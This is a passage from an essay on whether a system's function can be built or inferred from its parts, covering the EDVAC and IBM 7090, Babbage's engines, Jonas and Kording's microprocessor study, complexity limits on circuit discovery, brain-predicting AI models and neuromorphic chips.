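John von Neumann's "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", which he had prepared by April 1945, applied a similar idea to an electronic computer. At the time, operators set up ENIAC for a new problem by plugging in cables and setting switches. In the EDVAC design, the program was a set of coded numbers stored alongside the data in a large rewritable memory, so operators could change the task by changing those numbers. The machine would fetch an instruction from memory, decode it, carry it out and fetch the next.

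The draft described the computing circuits in a notation based on McCulloch and Pitts's idealised neurons and called the main components "organs". Historians writing in Communications of the ACM regard the notation as a convenient way to describe digital logic, not as the source of the design. Calvin Mooers, who worked on a computer for the US Navy, recalled that von Neumann once used neuron symbols to explain the subject to Mooers's team, and that they would have found the language of electronics easier. The machine in the draft had one arithmetic unit and a single connection to its main memory, whereas a brain has huge numbers of cells working at once. Describing every part of the machine as a neuron would not make its arrangement any more like a brain's.

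Scholars disagree about whether Turing's theory led to von Neumann's design. The philosopher Jack Copeland argues that von Neumann himself gave Turing credit for the fundamental idea. Historians who found the text of lectures von Neumann wrote in 1945 dispute this. The text shows that he understood the universal machine well, but he used it only to introduce the subject and did not mention it in his detailed writing on computer design. Groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and the University of Pennsylvania had all started building computers without knowing about Turing's work.

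So the builders of the first computers had to know what the machines should do, but they didn't need a general theory of computation, or at least not that one. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers, for example, is a completely specified task, and mathematicians had known for centuries how to do it in small steps. Nobody has a comparable specification for most of what brains do.

Programming languages later separated function still further from parts. On IBM's large computers of the late 1950s, a programmer could write one named operation, and a translating program would replace it with the sequence of machine instructions it stood for. With Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, a programmer could write something close to an ordinary formula, with no reference to valves or even to the instructions of a particular machine.

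### Replacing the valves

In 1958 IBM announced the 7090, which Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 7090* describes as a transistorised version of the 709, an earlier computer that used valves. This is about as near to a controlled experiment as the history of computing gets, because the type of component changed while most of the logical design stayed the same. The two machines shared a reference manual. In a bulletin on the new machine, IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959), the company told customers that the instructions did the same things on both and that "only the time required for them is different". It gave these average times, in millionths of a second:

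| Operation | 709 (valves) | 7090 (transistors) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract | 24 | 4.8 | 5.0 times |
| Multiply | 190 | 27.8 | 6.8 times |
| Divide | 240 | 33.6 | 7.1 times |
| Floating-point add or subtract | 84 | 14.6 | 5.8 times |
| Floating-point multiply | 170 | 26.5 | 6.4 times |
| Floating-point divide | 216 | 31.2 | 6.9 times |

IBM said that the transistors cut the 7090's power and air conditioning needs by as much as 70 per cent, and that the machine cost less to install and run. It also advertised the circuits as more reliable. These are the manufacturer's own claims, but a customer's experience was similar. CERN, the European physics laboratory, installed a 7090 in 1963 and rated it about four times as powerful as the 709, according to CERN's *Just add "0*.

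The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. IBM also reorganised input and output so that the 7090 could read, write and compute at the same time, raised the maximum number of data channels from six to eight, and used faster memory. An addition took exactly two of the memory's 2.4-microsecond cycles, so the memory may have limited the speed of addition more than the transistors did. Some old programs also needed care. For example, the 7090 had no magnetic drum, so it normally skipped drum instructions and turned on a warning light.

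A program that added up a payroll on the valve-based 709 could run on the transistor-based 7090 and produce the same total. Valves and transistors work by very different physics, but its programmers did not have to know about either.

### Babbage's unfinished engines

Charles Babbage had the opposite problem, since he had a design but no machine. In 1834, a year before Henry invented the relay, he conceived the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer with a "store" for numbers and a separate "mill" to work on them. Punched cards would have controlled it, and it could have chosen its next step based on an earlier result. Weissberger points out in *Charles Babbage, 'Irascible Genius,' and the First Computer* that it would not have stored its program internally. Babbage kept revising the design until he died in 1871, and never seriously tried to build the whole machine.

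Babbage had already failed to build a simpler machine, Difference Engine No. 1. It could only produce mathematical tables by repeated addition, and it needed about 25,000 parts. Doron Swade, a curator at London's Science Museum, found no evidence from the time to support the claim, often made in histories of computing, that Victorian engineers could not make the parts precisely enough. He reports in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* that measurements of the surviving parts show Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, could repeat a part to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch.

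But Clement made only about 12,000 of the parts before he and Babbage fell out over money. By then the British government had spent £17,470 on the project, at a time when a new steam locomotive cost £784. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* attributes the failure at least as much to politics, economics and personalities as to technology. Babbage could get parts that were good enough, but not in the quantity he needed at a price the government would keep paying.

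Swade's team tested the design by building Babbage's later machine, Difference Engine No. 2, from his drawings of 1847 to 1849. They found that Babbage had left out a way to lock the number wheels after setting them, and that the mechanism for carrying tens could not work as drawn because the wheels turned the wrong way. The team corrected these faults using only techniques available to Babbage. The finished 4,000-part calculating section kept jamming for months, and completed its first full calculation on 29 November 1991.

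The machine shows that Babbage's principles were sound and that nineteenth-century precision was enough. It leaves open whether a Victorian workshop could have finished the job at a reasonable cost, because the team used modern machine tools to make the many identical parts. How good the parts have to be depends on the design. The machine's carrying mechanism worked properly only after the engineers had adjusted pieces to within a few thousandths of an inch. A simpler difference engine, which the Swedish inventors Georg and Edvard Scheutz completed in 1843, worked with a wooden frame and much rougher parts.

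By 1835, both the relay and an outline of a general-purpose computer existed, but about a century passed before anyone built such a computer from relays. Babbage's design used toothed wheels that each held a decimal digit. Converting it into a network of switches would have required a systematic way to express arithmetic in terms of open and closed contacts, which Shannon did not provide until the 1930s.

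### How far the comparison with brains holds

Engineers usually design computers in separate levels, so that a programmer can ignore the circuits and a circuit designer can ignore the electrons. Brains evolved, and natural selection does not favor designs for being easy to understand. There may be no compact theory that does for neurons what Boolean algebra did for relays, although people who build neural hardware are looking for one. The history of computing therefore gives little support to the hope that neuroscience only needs someone to find such a theory, as Shannon did for relay circuits. The same parts can still do different things in different arrangements, however those arrangements came about. But evolution found arrangements that work without understanding anything, so the computer's history cannot show that understanding is the only way to find one.

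Another difference is that brains already exist. In 1906 nobody could open a working computer and trace its wires, so anyone who wanted one had to invent the arrangement of its parts. A neuroscientist can at least try to record an arrangement that works. The comparison with computers is therefore weak evidence against copying a brain, and it leaves open whether copying one would require a theory of how it works. It does suggest that recording the wiring may not be enough. A perfect duplicate of the EDVAC's circuits would be useless with an empty memory, because the wiring of a stored-program machine does not determine its task. If much of what a brain can do similarly depends on the settings of its connections, a copy would need those settings too.

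Someone copying a system might also not know what its parts are for. Swade's team could repair the Difference Engine's faulty carrying mechanism because they knew it was supposed to carry tens. Someone who finds a doubtful connection in a map of a brain usually doesn't know what the connection is for. But a neuroscientist may be able to compare a model with a living brain, while the museum had only drawings.

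Most physical details of a digital part also don't affect the rest of the machine. A relay contact counts as open or closed even if it is a little worn, and a two-state valve circuit returns to one of its two levels after a small disturbance. This is why IBM could replace valves with transistors in the 7090 and keep the same instructions. More of a neuron's physical details may matter, because spike timing, adaptation and neuromodulators can all affect what the cell does. A substitute that produced the right spikes in one set of conditions could fail in another. The 7090 is therefore poor evidence that a brain's functions would survive a change of substrate. The claim that parts do not determine function still holds, and it may even be stronger for neurons, because they have more relevant properties for a builder to set.

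The last difference is that the history continued after the 7090. Turing's machine has no limit on the number of steps it can take, but von Neumann pointed out in his 1945 lectures that nobody can wait forever for an answer. A calculation that kept the 709 busy for a year would take the 7090 about ten weeks at five times the speed. CERN connected its 7090 to machines that scanned photographs of particle tracks, and processed more than 300,000 frames of film automatically. Over the following decades, transistors became cheap enough that methods that would have been hopeless with valves became practical, including the training of large neural networks. Better parts only make a given program run faster, but they also let people try programs and methods that were impractical before, although someone still has to think of the methods. Cheap, fast artificial neurons could help builders of brain-like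 machines in the same way, even if they came with no instructions for using them.

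## Whether function can be worked out from parts and their activity

A builder who cannot design a brain's arrangement could try to find it by recording how a real brain's cells connect and what they do. John von Neumann was pessimistic about this approach in a November 1946 letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He reasoned from McCulloch and Pitts's result that if some network can produce almost any exactly specified behaviour, behaviour alone gives no clue to the mechanism behind it. Finding the mechanism would take work at the scale of single cells, and he thought the available methods were hopelessly crude. He compared them to studying the ENIAC computer with no instrument smaller than about two feet across and no way of interfering with it gentler than a fire hose. He suggested starting with something far simpler than a brain, such as a virus.

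Better instruments would answer only part of this complaint. In "Can a biologist fix a radio?" (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined colleagues who knew no electronics trying to understand a radio with the methods they used on cells. They would buy many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles at short range, and note which damaged parts went with which faults. The resulting catalogue of important parts would not help much with a radio whose parts were intact but out of tune. Lazebnik regarded repair as a test of understanding and argued that biologists needed a precise language like that of engineers' circuit diagrams.

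### A chip as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out something like Lazebnik's imaginary experiment on a computer chip. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a closely related version, in the Atari games console. The Visual6502 project had already removed the casing from several chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. This produced a netlist, a complete record of which component connects to which. A simulator based on the netlist can calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

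The games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall served as the chip's behaviours. The simulated chip only started each game and ran it for ten seconds. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

The chip is a good test because engineers already know how it works. Like the machine in von Neumann's EDVAC draft, it carries out instructions one at a time, moving or combining numbers held in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover any of this from perfect data.

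The first analysis used an algorithm designed for brain connectomes to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. It separated transistors that hold a stored bit from others that mostly invert a signal, and it picked out a group that controls the registers' access to a shared set of wires. These groups do have different roles, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so it would be wrong to treat them as different kinds of parts, as a biologist might. A list of groups also doesn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

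Next they damaged the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study brains with lesions. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. In 1,565 cases the damage had no effect, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

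Each of those 186 transistors does a small general job, such as part of an addition, which happened to matter for the opening of one game and not the others, so it would be misleading to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Studying the transistors also could not show what distinguishes the games, because the console reads each game's instructions from a cartridge. A transistor jammed on can also disrupt circuits that would have worked without it, so a failure does not prove that the game needed that transistor.

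### Activity that looks like a brain's

The other analyses used recordings of activity. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Neuroscientists call such a relationship a tuning curve and have often used it to infer what a cell does. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, with a clear peak at one level. None of the five the researchers displayed directly helped set the brightness. The tuning probably arose because different stages of the game involve both different pictures and different computations.

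Correlations between transistors were also misleading. Among 64 transistors during Space Invaders, most pairs had almost no correlation, which suggests that they act independently. But a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how often larger groups switched together. The XOR circuit is an extreme example. If separate coin tosses determine whether A and B are active, and C is active when exactly one of them is, then no two of the three are correlated. If all three were independent, they would all be active one time in eight, but they never are. Recordings from real neurons also show weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across the whole group. Since very simple interactions in the chip produce similar statistics, the statistics reveal little about what either system is computing.

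The researchers averaged the switching over patches of the chip to imitate electrodes and brain scanners, which pick up many cells at once. Each region had its own rhythms, and the mixture of slow and fast fluctuations resembled that in a brain. Many neuroscientists interpret such a mixture as a sign that the brain operates near a critical point, and such rhythms as clues to how regions communicate. On the chip, though, the rhythms are a by-product of repetitive computation. Jonas and Kording say they had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies.

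They then used Granger causality to test which regions influenced others. One signal "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other signal beyond those based on that signal's own past. The method correctly detected that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and the registers, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. It also falsely detected communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Better prediction does not prove influence, because an unrecorded source might drive both signals, one slightly before the other.

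Finally, they looked for a few underlying patterns in the activity of all 3,510 transistors. Over 100,000 time steps, this activity makes a table V of 351 million numbers. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table as

V ≈ WH

where H contains a few signals that vary over time and W gives the weight of each signal in each transistor, with no negative numbers in either. Six signals, a number the researchers chose because it gave the most interpretable results, reduce the table to about 621,000 numbers. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real and important parts of its operation. But the researchers recognised them by comparing the results with a list of 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and finding them still did not explain how the chip processes information.

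### The copy that worked

The same netlist was good enough to run the games, even though the attempt to explain the processor failed. Jonas and Kording write that the reconstruction allows them to simulate the processor perfectly, and that their study would have been impossible without it.

The simulation supports both sides of the dispute about parts. People who hope to copy a brain can point out that the simulator works by following the connections and applying the transistor's rule, without any account of what the adders are for. But anyone who expects a copy to explain the brain has to accept that the researchers were still far from an explanation, even with a perfect copy on which they could run every possible experiment.

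The copy needed more than photographs of the wiring. The transistor's response to its inputs was already known and never varies, whereas neurons are far more complex and partly random. The images also lacked one layer of the chip, so the Visual6502 team inferred another 1,018 transistors from the layout of the rest. These transistors hold wires at a high voltage unless something pulls them low. People who had never seen a digital circuit would have struggled to infer them. The simulation also needed the contents of the game cartridges. Of the four games available, Jonas and Kording kept the three that reliably produced pictures. Their "perfect" simulation is therefore a strong result, but it covers ten seconds of three games and depended on prior knowledge of how such chips work.

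### Objections to the chip study

The most obvious objection is that a processor is organised quite unlike a brain. Its transistors have three terminals, while a typical neuron has thousands of inputs. Methods that fail on a processor might work on a brain, especially if brain regions are more specialised. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and warn against generalising too freely. They add that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it has few components, no randomness and no hidden activity.

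Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, argued that one small group's failure does not show that a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools and theories, must also fail. Communications of the ACM reported that he compared neuroscience with astronomy, where centuries of data on the planets explained little until Kepler found the laws of their motion and Newton found the forces behind them. On this view, neuroscience mainly lacks theories, and there is good evidence that the brain follows principles not yet discovered.

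The study supports Lewicki's view of the value of theory. Jonas and Kording applied each method without a hypothesis about the chip, and they say they could have searched for adders if they had known it contained them. But neuroscientists cannot assume that an evolved brain contains such neatly defined parts.

The games are also a poor way to test what a transistor does, because starting one uses many of the chip's functions at once. An experimenter who could make the chip repeat a single addition, then a single subtraction, would learn much more from damaging a transistor. Jonas and Kording agree, but reply that neuroscientists face the same problem, since even a simple task for an animal involves attention, several senses and movement. They draw the fairly narrow conclusion that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they were using. The seven analyses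 show that brain-like statistics are weak evidence about function, but leave open whether some sequence of experiments could work.

### How hard it is to find the circuit responsible

In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) analyses mathematically how many experiments it would take to find the neurons responsible for a behaviour. He assumes that the experimenter has a complete connectome, can silence or stimulate any set of neurons, and can record from all of them.

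A made-up circuit with five neurons shows the difficulty. An animal performs a movement if all six of its muscles contract. Each muscle contracts if at least one of its neurons fires:

| Neuron | Muscles it drives |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 |
| D | 2, 5 |
| E | 3, 6 |

Silencing any single neuron has no effect, because two neurons drive each muscle. An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that none of the five mattered. Suppose she instead silences them one after another and leaves each one off if the movement survives. If she starts with A, she can turn off both A and B, but then she needs C, D and E. Those three are a sufficient circuit, and she can't remove any of them without stopping the movement. But it is not the smallest sufficient circuit, since A and B alone would have been enough. To stop the movement, she has to silence A or B together with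 one of C, D and E, which gives six possible pairs.

She could test all 32 combinations of five neurons, but 302 neurons have 2^302, or about 10^91, far too many to test. As with the number of possible wirings, the size of the search does not prove that it is difficult. Ramaswamy points out that a road map can have exponentially many routes between two towns, yet a standard algorithm finds the shortest in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of places.

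The harder step is to show that no such shortcut exists. Computer scientists know hundreds of problems, called NP-complete, for which a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody has found a method that is always fast at finding one. A method is fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Finding the smallest sufficient set in circuits like the one above is equivalent to a well-known problem of this kind, which is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible.

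Ramaswamy shows how to turn NP-complete problems into neural circuits, so that anyone who could quickly answer certain questions about every circuit could also solve those problems quickly. The six questions include what the smallest sufficient circuit is, which neurons are indispensable, and how many sets of neurons of a given size are just large enough to abolish the behaviour. Ramaswamy concludes that answering them takes exponentially many experiments in general unless P = NP. P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time methods, and a stronger conjecture is needed to exclude everything short of exponential growth, but the practical implication is much the same. An exact simulation would not remove the difficulty, because each run is another experiment.

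Even if the number of tests grows only modestly with the number of neurons, testing a living person's brain could take too long. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and an 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so testing each neuron once, at one test a second, would take about 34 lifetimes.

An easier problem is to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal would break it. Repeated halving can solve this in about 40 experiments for a brain of a hundred billion neurons. The experimenter lists the neurons and keeps only the first half active. If the behaviour survives, she looks for the breaking point in that half, and if it fails, she restores some of the second half. Each test halves the range left to search, until she finds a single neuron whose addition restores the behaviour. However, the circuit may still contain billions of neurons that do nothing useful.

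Artificial networks, which researchers can inspect completely, have the same problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed networks of simple layered units and found that many questions about their circuits are NP-hard. Keeping the network shallow does not help in general, and for many of these questions even finding a guaranteed approximation is intractable. Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder than finding one that works for a particular input, which helps to explain why a circuit that seems to account for a network's behaviour in tests can fail on new inputs. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reached a similar conclusion about explaining minds from their physical parts.

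Adolfi and colleagues also found questions that a computer can answer quickly, such as which units respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another (for example, pictures with and without a face). But this is close to the tuning-curve analysis that misled Jonas and Kording, and the answer may reveal little about what each unit contributes.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every circuit, but a particular brain may be much easier to analyze than the hardest circuits one can construct. Its wiring might have a regular structure that researchers can exploit. Some of the hard questions can also be translated into a standard logic puzzle for which good practical solvers exist, and Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Ramaswamy anticipates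 this objection and raises a concern that is reasonable but not part of the proof: the hard circuits look rather simple, so more complicated ones may be no easier.

One can also doubt that understanding requires answers to these six questions. Ramaswamy counts an understanding as comprehensive only if it lets someone answer them quickly. By that standard, the engineers who designed the 6502 probably did not fully understand it. They could explain every step of an addition, but they had no quick way to name the smallest set of transistors that would start Donkey Kong. Their knowledge was instead a description of the chip in terms of registers and adders, and the theorems do not show how hard it is for someone else to arrive at such a description.

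The theorems have even less bearing on copying a brain, because a simulator runs all the circuits and does not have to find the smallest one for any function. Someone who designs a system from a description of its task also avoids that search. The theorems weigh most heavily against the hope that, with complete data and enough computing power, there is a method that will always turn a wiring diagram into a list of what each part is for.

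### Predicting a brain without explaining it

Recent AI work uses large amounts of brain data differently, training an artificial network to predict neural activity while leaving open how the brain produces it. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a project in which Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford recorded from the visual cortex of mice while the mice watched action films. The resulting "digital twin" can predict how the recorded neurons will respond to new images. Such a model does not need the brain's wiring, and its own parts need not resemble neurons, so it copies the activity of a piece of brain without emulating it.

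Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that these models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models this year. On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

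Ellie Pavlick, who studies AI at Brown University, is among the doubters. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she told The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). The Transmitter's essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* also uses the comparison with planets. It describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. The network predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. When the researchers trained it further to infer the gravitational forces, its answers were nonsense, and the law of gravity they implied changed with the sample of data. The network had apparently learned many rules of thumb that worked for the orbits it was trained on, rather than the law behind them.

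The experiment shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model has found the underlying rule, but it does not rule out that some model could. A network trained on brains may also still be useful to someone who can find regularities in it. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that these models succeed on new animals and related tasks because groups of neurons share patterns of activity across individuals. Researchers have also used one to predict which visual area a mouse neuron came from and to distinguish as many as 11 types of excitatory cell. These results give real information about the parts, but they are the kind that came most easily on the 6502, where sorting transistors by role did not reveal how the chip worked.

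The essay is less hopeful about leaving out the body. With enough recordings, a network could in principle learn everything that happens between the eye and the cortex, or between the cortex and the muscles. But these steps also depend on attention, the state of the body and perhaps a lifetime of experience, so collecting enough data may be impractical. Even without an explanation, such models could help doctors decide which neurons to stimulate to treat a disease.

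For that purpose, a model has to predict what happens when somebody intervenes, which is a more demanding test than predicting responses to ordinary images. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026) reported that leading models had appeared to predict brain activity equally well, but differed when researchers used them to design images that would precisely control the firing of neurons and showed those images to monkeys. Similarly, a perfect record of the chip's activity was compatible with several wrong accounts of what its transistors did.

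## Chips that imitate neurons

Engineers have also approached the problem from the opposite direction, building artificial neurons first and then looking for uses for them. Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, began this work in the 1980s and, according to Indiveri (2021), coined the word "neuromorphic" for the resulting chips. Energy efficiency was a large part of the appeal. In *Neuromorphic electronic systems* (1990), Mead assumed that a brain has about 10^15 synapses and that each receives about ten pulses a second, which makes 10^16 operations a second. A brain runs on a few watts, so each operation uses roughly 10^-16 joules, about a billionth of what Mead thought an operation used on the digital technology of the time. Stanford Medicine's *Mind in the machine* gives a lower figure of 100 trillion synapses, which would reduce the brain's advantage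 by a factor of ten, to about a hundred million.

### Transistors in place of membranes

Mead attributed the difference mainly to the brain's use of "elementary physical phenomena as computational primitives". A digital chip adds two numbers with dozens of transistors, each forced fully on or off. But if two currents flow into the same wire, the wire carries their sum without an adder circuit.

He found a similar shortcut inside the transistor. A digital circuit holds a transistor's control voltage either well above a threshold or close to zero. Just below the threshold a very small current still gets through, and it grows exponentially with the control voltage V:

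I = I₀ exp(κV/U_T)

I₀ and κ depend on the transistor, and U_T is about 25 millivolts at room temperature. If κ is 0.7, an extra 82 millivolts multiplies the current by ten. The current grows exponentially because the charges must cross an energy barrier, and only a few have enough thermal energy to do so. Lowering the barrier slightly lets many more across. Ions crossing a nerve cell's membrane face energy barriers too, and over part of its range their current also grows roughly exponentially with voltage. Furber (2023), in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, describes this analogy between the two sets of equations as the focus of Mead's early work.

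In a silicon neuron, a capacitor acts as the membrane. One transistor feeds it current and another lets some leak away, as in the integrate-and-fire equation. When the voltage reaches a threshold, an amplifier feeds extra current back into the capacitor and drives the voltage up sharply, as sodium ions do in a nerve cell. A slower circuit then drains the capacitor, as potassium ions do. The neuron circuit in Indiveri's slides *Neuromorphic Intelligence* (2025) has parts named after these ions. Designers can imitate adaptation by adding a circuit that removes a little more charge after every spike.

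The tiny currents also make the circuit run at roughly the pace of a biological neuron. A 1-picofarad capacitor fed with 10 picoamps gains 10 millivolts every millisecond, so it would reach a threshold of 200 millivolts in 20 milliseconds and fire about 50 times a second. With a current a million times larger, it would reach the threshold in 20 nanoseconds.

The best-known early success was the silicon retina, which Misha Mahowald developed with Mead. Each light sensor gives an output proportional to the logarithm of the brightness. A grid of resistors averages the outputs of neighbouring sensors, and the chip outputs the difference between each sensor and its local average, so it responds most strongly at edges. If white paper reflects eight times as much light as black ink, the difference between the logarithms of their brightness is the same in sunlight as under a lamp, so the chip works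 across a wide range of lighting.

Mahowald and Mead knew roughly how the layers of a real retina connect and what its comparisons are good for. They built that arrangement into their chip, rather than making silicon neurons and waiting to see what the neurons would do.

Later chips made the connections between neurons programmable. A flat chip has no room for thousands of separate wires to every neuron, so engineers adopted address-event representation, which *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) counts among the advances that let these systems grow. When a neuron fires, the chip sends that neuron's number along a shared line, and a table in memory determines which other neurons receive the spike. The table specifies the network, much as the tape of Turing's universal machine specifies which machine to imitate. If the table is empty, the neurons are not connected to each other.

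### One device with fifteen firing patterns

A good silicon neuron can take hundreds of transistors, which led some researchers to look for a material that spikes by itself. *Novel Memristor Neuron Circuits Offer Building Blocks for Mimicking the Brain* (HRL Laboratories, 2018) reported small circuits based on vanadium dioxide that reproduced 23 known behaviours of nerve cells. *Third-order nanocircuit elements for neuromorphic engineering* (Kumar, Williams and Wang, 2020) described a single device that did much of this without a surrounding circuit.

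The device's working part is a thin layer of niobium dioxide. Texas A&M's *New brain cell like nanodevices work together to identify mutations in viruses* (2020) explains that a small voltage heats the layer until it reaches a critical temperature and changes from an insulator to a conductor. As current flows, the layer cools and becomes an insulator again. This cycle produces a pulse shaped much like a nerve cell's spike. By changing the voltage, the researchers obtained about 15 firing patterns, including steady firing, bursts and chaos.

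"Third-order" means that three physical quantities in the device change over time and influence one another. A smooth system with one such quantity and a constant input can settle or grow without limit, but it cannot oscillate. With two quantities it can oscillate regularly, and it needs at least three to be chaotic. Kumar, Williams and Wang deliberately matched the mathematical structure of a neuron, so their device is a closer imitation than a component that only produces pulses. Williams wrote in The Conversation that he and a co-author set out the requirements in 2013, and that Kumar and others then spent five years finding the right composition and structure.

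The researchers wired together a small number of the devices (24 according to Texas A&M, 20 according to Williams) in a pattern inspired by the pathway between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The network had to identify the mutant strains in a family of viruses from short fragments of their genes, a toy version of a problem in genetics. Within a few microseconds, it settled into a state that indicated the genome of a mutant strain.

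Kumar had made this possible by encoding the rules for joining fragments in the programmable capacitors that connected the devices. The state in which the network settled then gave the answer. The devices made the calculation fast and efficient, but none of their 15 firing patterns had anything to do with viruses. The team next planned to add other firing patterns, learning and memory, so the demonstration evidently did not need everything the device could do.

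More recent devices imitate parts of the neuron that the simple models leave out. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (Mendolia, Indiveri and colleagues, 2025) returns to transistors with a neuron design that neuromodulation can adjust. At Stanford, Kwabena Boahen and colleagues made a transistor that acts like a stretch of dendrite and responds to the order in which signals arrive. For example, it might pass on a signal if neurons A, B and C fire in that order but not if B fires first. Boahen hopes that sparse, ordered signals of this kind will save a great deal of energy. But ten input neurons can produce 720 different ordered sequences of three, and someone or something has to choose which of them each dendrite should recognise.

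### Large systems and where their networks come from

Boahen's laboratory finished an earlier machine, Neurogrid, in 2010, with a million ordinary silicon neurons and 6 billion synapses. Stanford Medicine reports that it used about 100,000 times less energy than a conventional computer simulating as many neurons. A human brain has 80,000 times as many neurons as Neurogrid but needs only three times the power, so the brain uses about 27,000 times less power per neuron.

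Intel's Loihi chips use digital circuits, which calculate a neuron's voltage instead of storing it on a capacitor. Furber notes that digital designs behave more consistently and can use the most advanced manufacturing, while analogue ones are more energy-efficient. The first Loihi has 128 cores with 1,024 integrate-and-fire neurons each, or 131,072 in total, according to *Mapping and Validating a Point Neuron Model on Intel's Neuromorphic Hardware Loihi*. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 second-generation chips into Hala Point, a system with room for about 1.15 billion neurons, about 16 times as many as a mouse has.

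Some of the most impressive results on Loihi come from networks that people derived from a theory of the task. One such task is sparse coding, which means describing a signal x, such as a patch of an image, using as few standard patterns d₁, d₂ and so on as possible. The method known as LASSO looks for weights aᵢ that minimise

½|x − Σ aᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises use of the patterns, with weight λ. To solve this with neurons, the designer gives each pattern its own neuron. If every pattern has length 1, neuron i receives an input equal to the overlap dᵢ·x, and an active neuron j inhibits it in proportion to the overlap dᵢ·dⱼ, so neurons with similar patterns compete.

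Suppose two neurons represent the patterns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the signal is (2, 0) and the threshold is 0.2. The neurons start with inputs of 2 and 1.6, both above the threshold. The first settles at an activity of 2 − 0.2, or 1.8. Its inhibition reduces the second neuron's input to 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.8, or 0.16, which is below the threshold, so the second becomes inactive. The formula determines every connection before the chip is used. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a review of how artificial neurons compute and learn, reports results for the largest problem of this type that fitted on one Loihi chip, with about 100,000 unknowns. The chip was up to 100,000 times faster than a conventional processor and used up to a million times less energy.

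For tasks without such a theory, engineers usually train a network on other hardware. Al Mubasher and Awad report that engineers typically train large spiking networks on graphics processors, the chips used for mainstream AI, and move them to neuromorphic hardware only when they are ready for use. Engineers can also convert an ordinary trained network into a spiking one. Early converted networks needed two or three thousand time steps to classify a picture, while a recent one needs about eight.

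A third group copies a brain. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (Hwang, Falcone and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Sandia National Laboratories that put the wiring map, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly on Loihi hardware, including 50 million synapses. Slides by Aimone, who leads the work, report a hundredfold speedup for simulations of small connectomes but don't establish what the simulated activity computes.

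In each case the arrangement came from outside the hardware, either from mathematics, from training on other machines or from a fly.

### The missing theory

Some people in the field think neuromorphic computing lacks the kind of formal foundation that Boolean algebra and the Turing machine gave digital computing. Jaeger (2020) makes this point in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, but warns against looking for a single founding idea, because digital computing rests on many theories, including those of programming languages, compilers and computational complexity. In 2023, Jaeger, Beatriz Noheda and Wilfred van der Wiel proposed building a theory of physical computers from what can be measured in them. Turing had worked in the opposite direction, starting from a person following rules for manipulating symbols.

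Youhui Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed a more practical idea in 2020, called neuromorphic completeness. Hardware is neuromorphic complete if it can approximate any function a Turing machine can compute, to within whatever error the user allows. A compiler could then translate one program for many chips, much as Fortran let programmers write code without considering the details of each machine. They wrote software that did this for several kinds of hardware.

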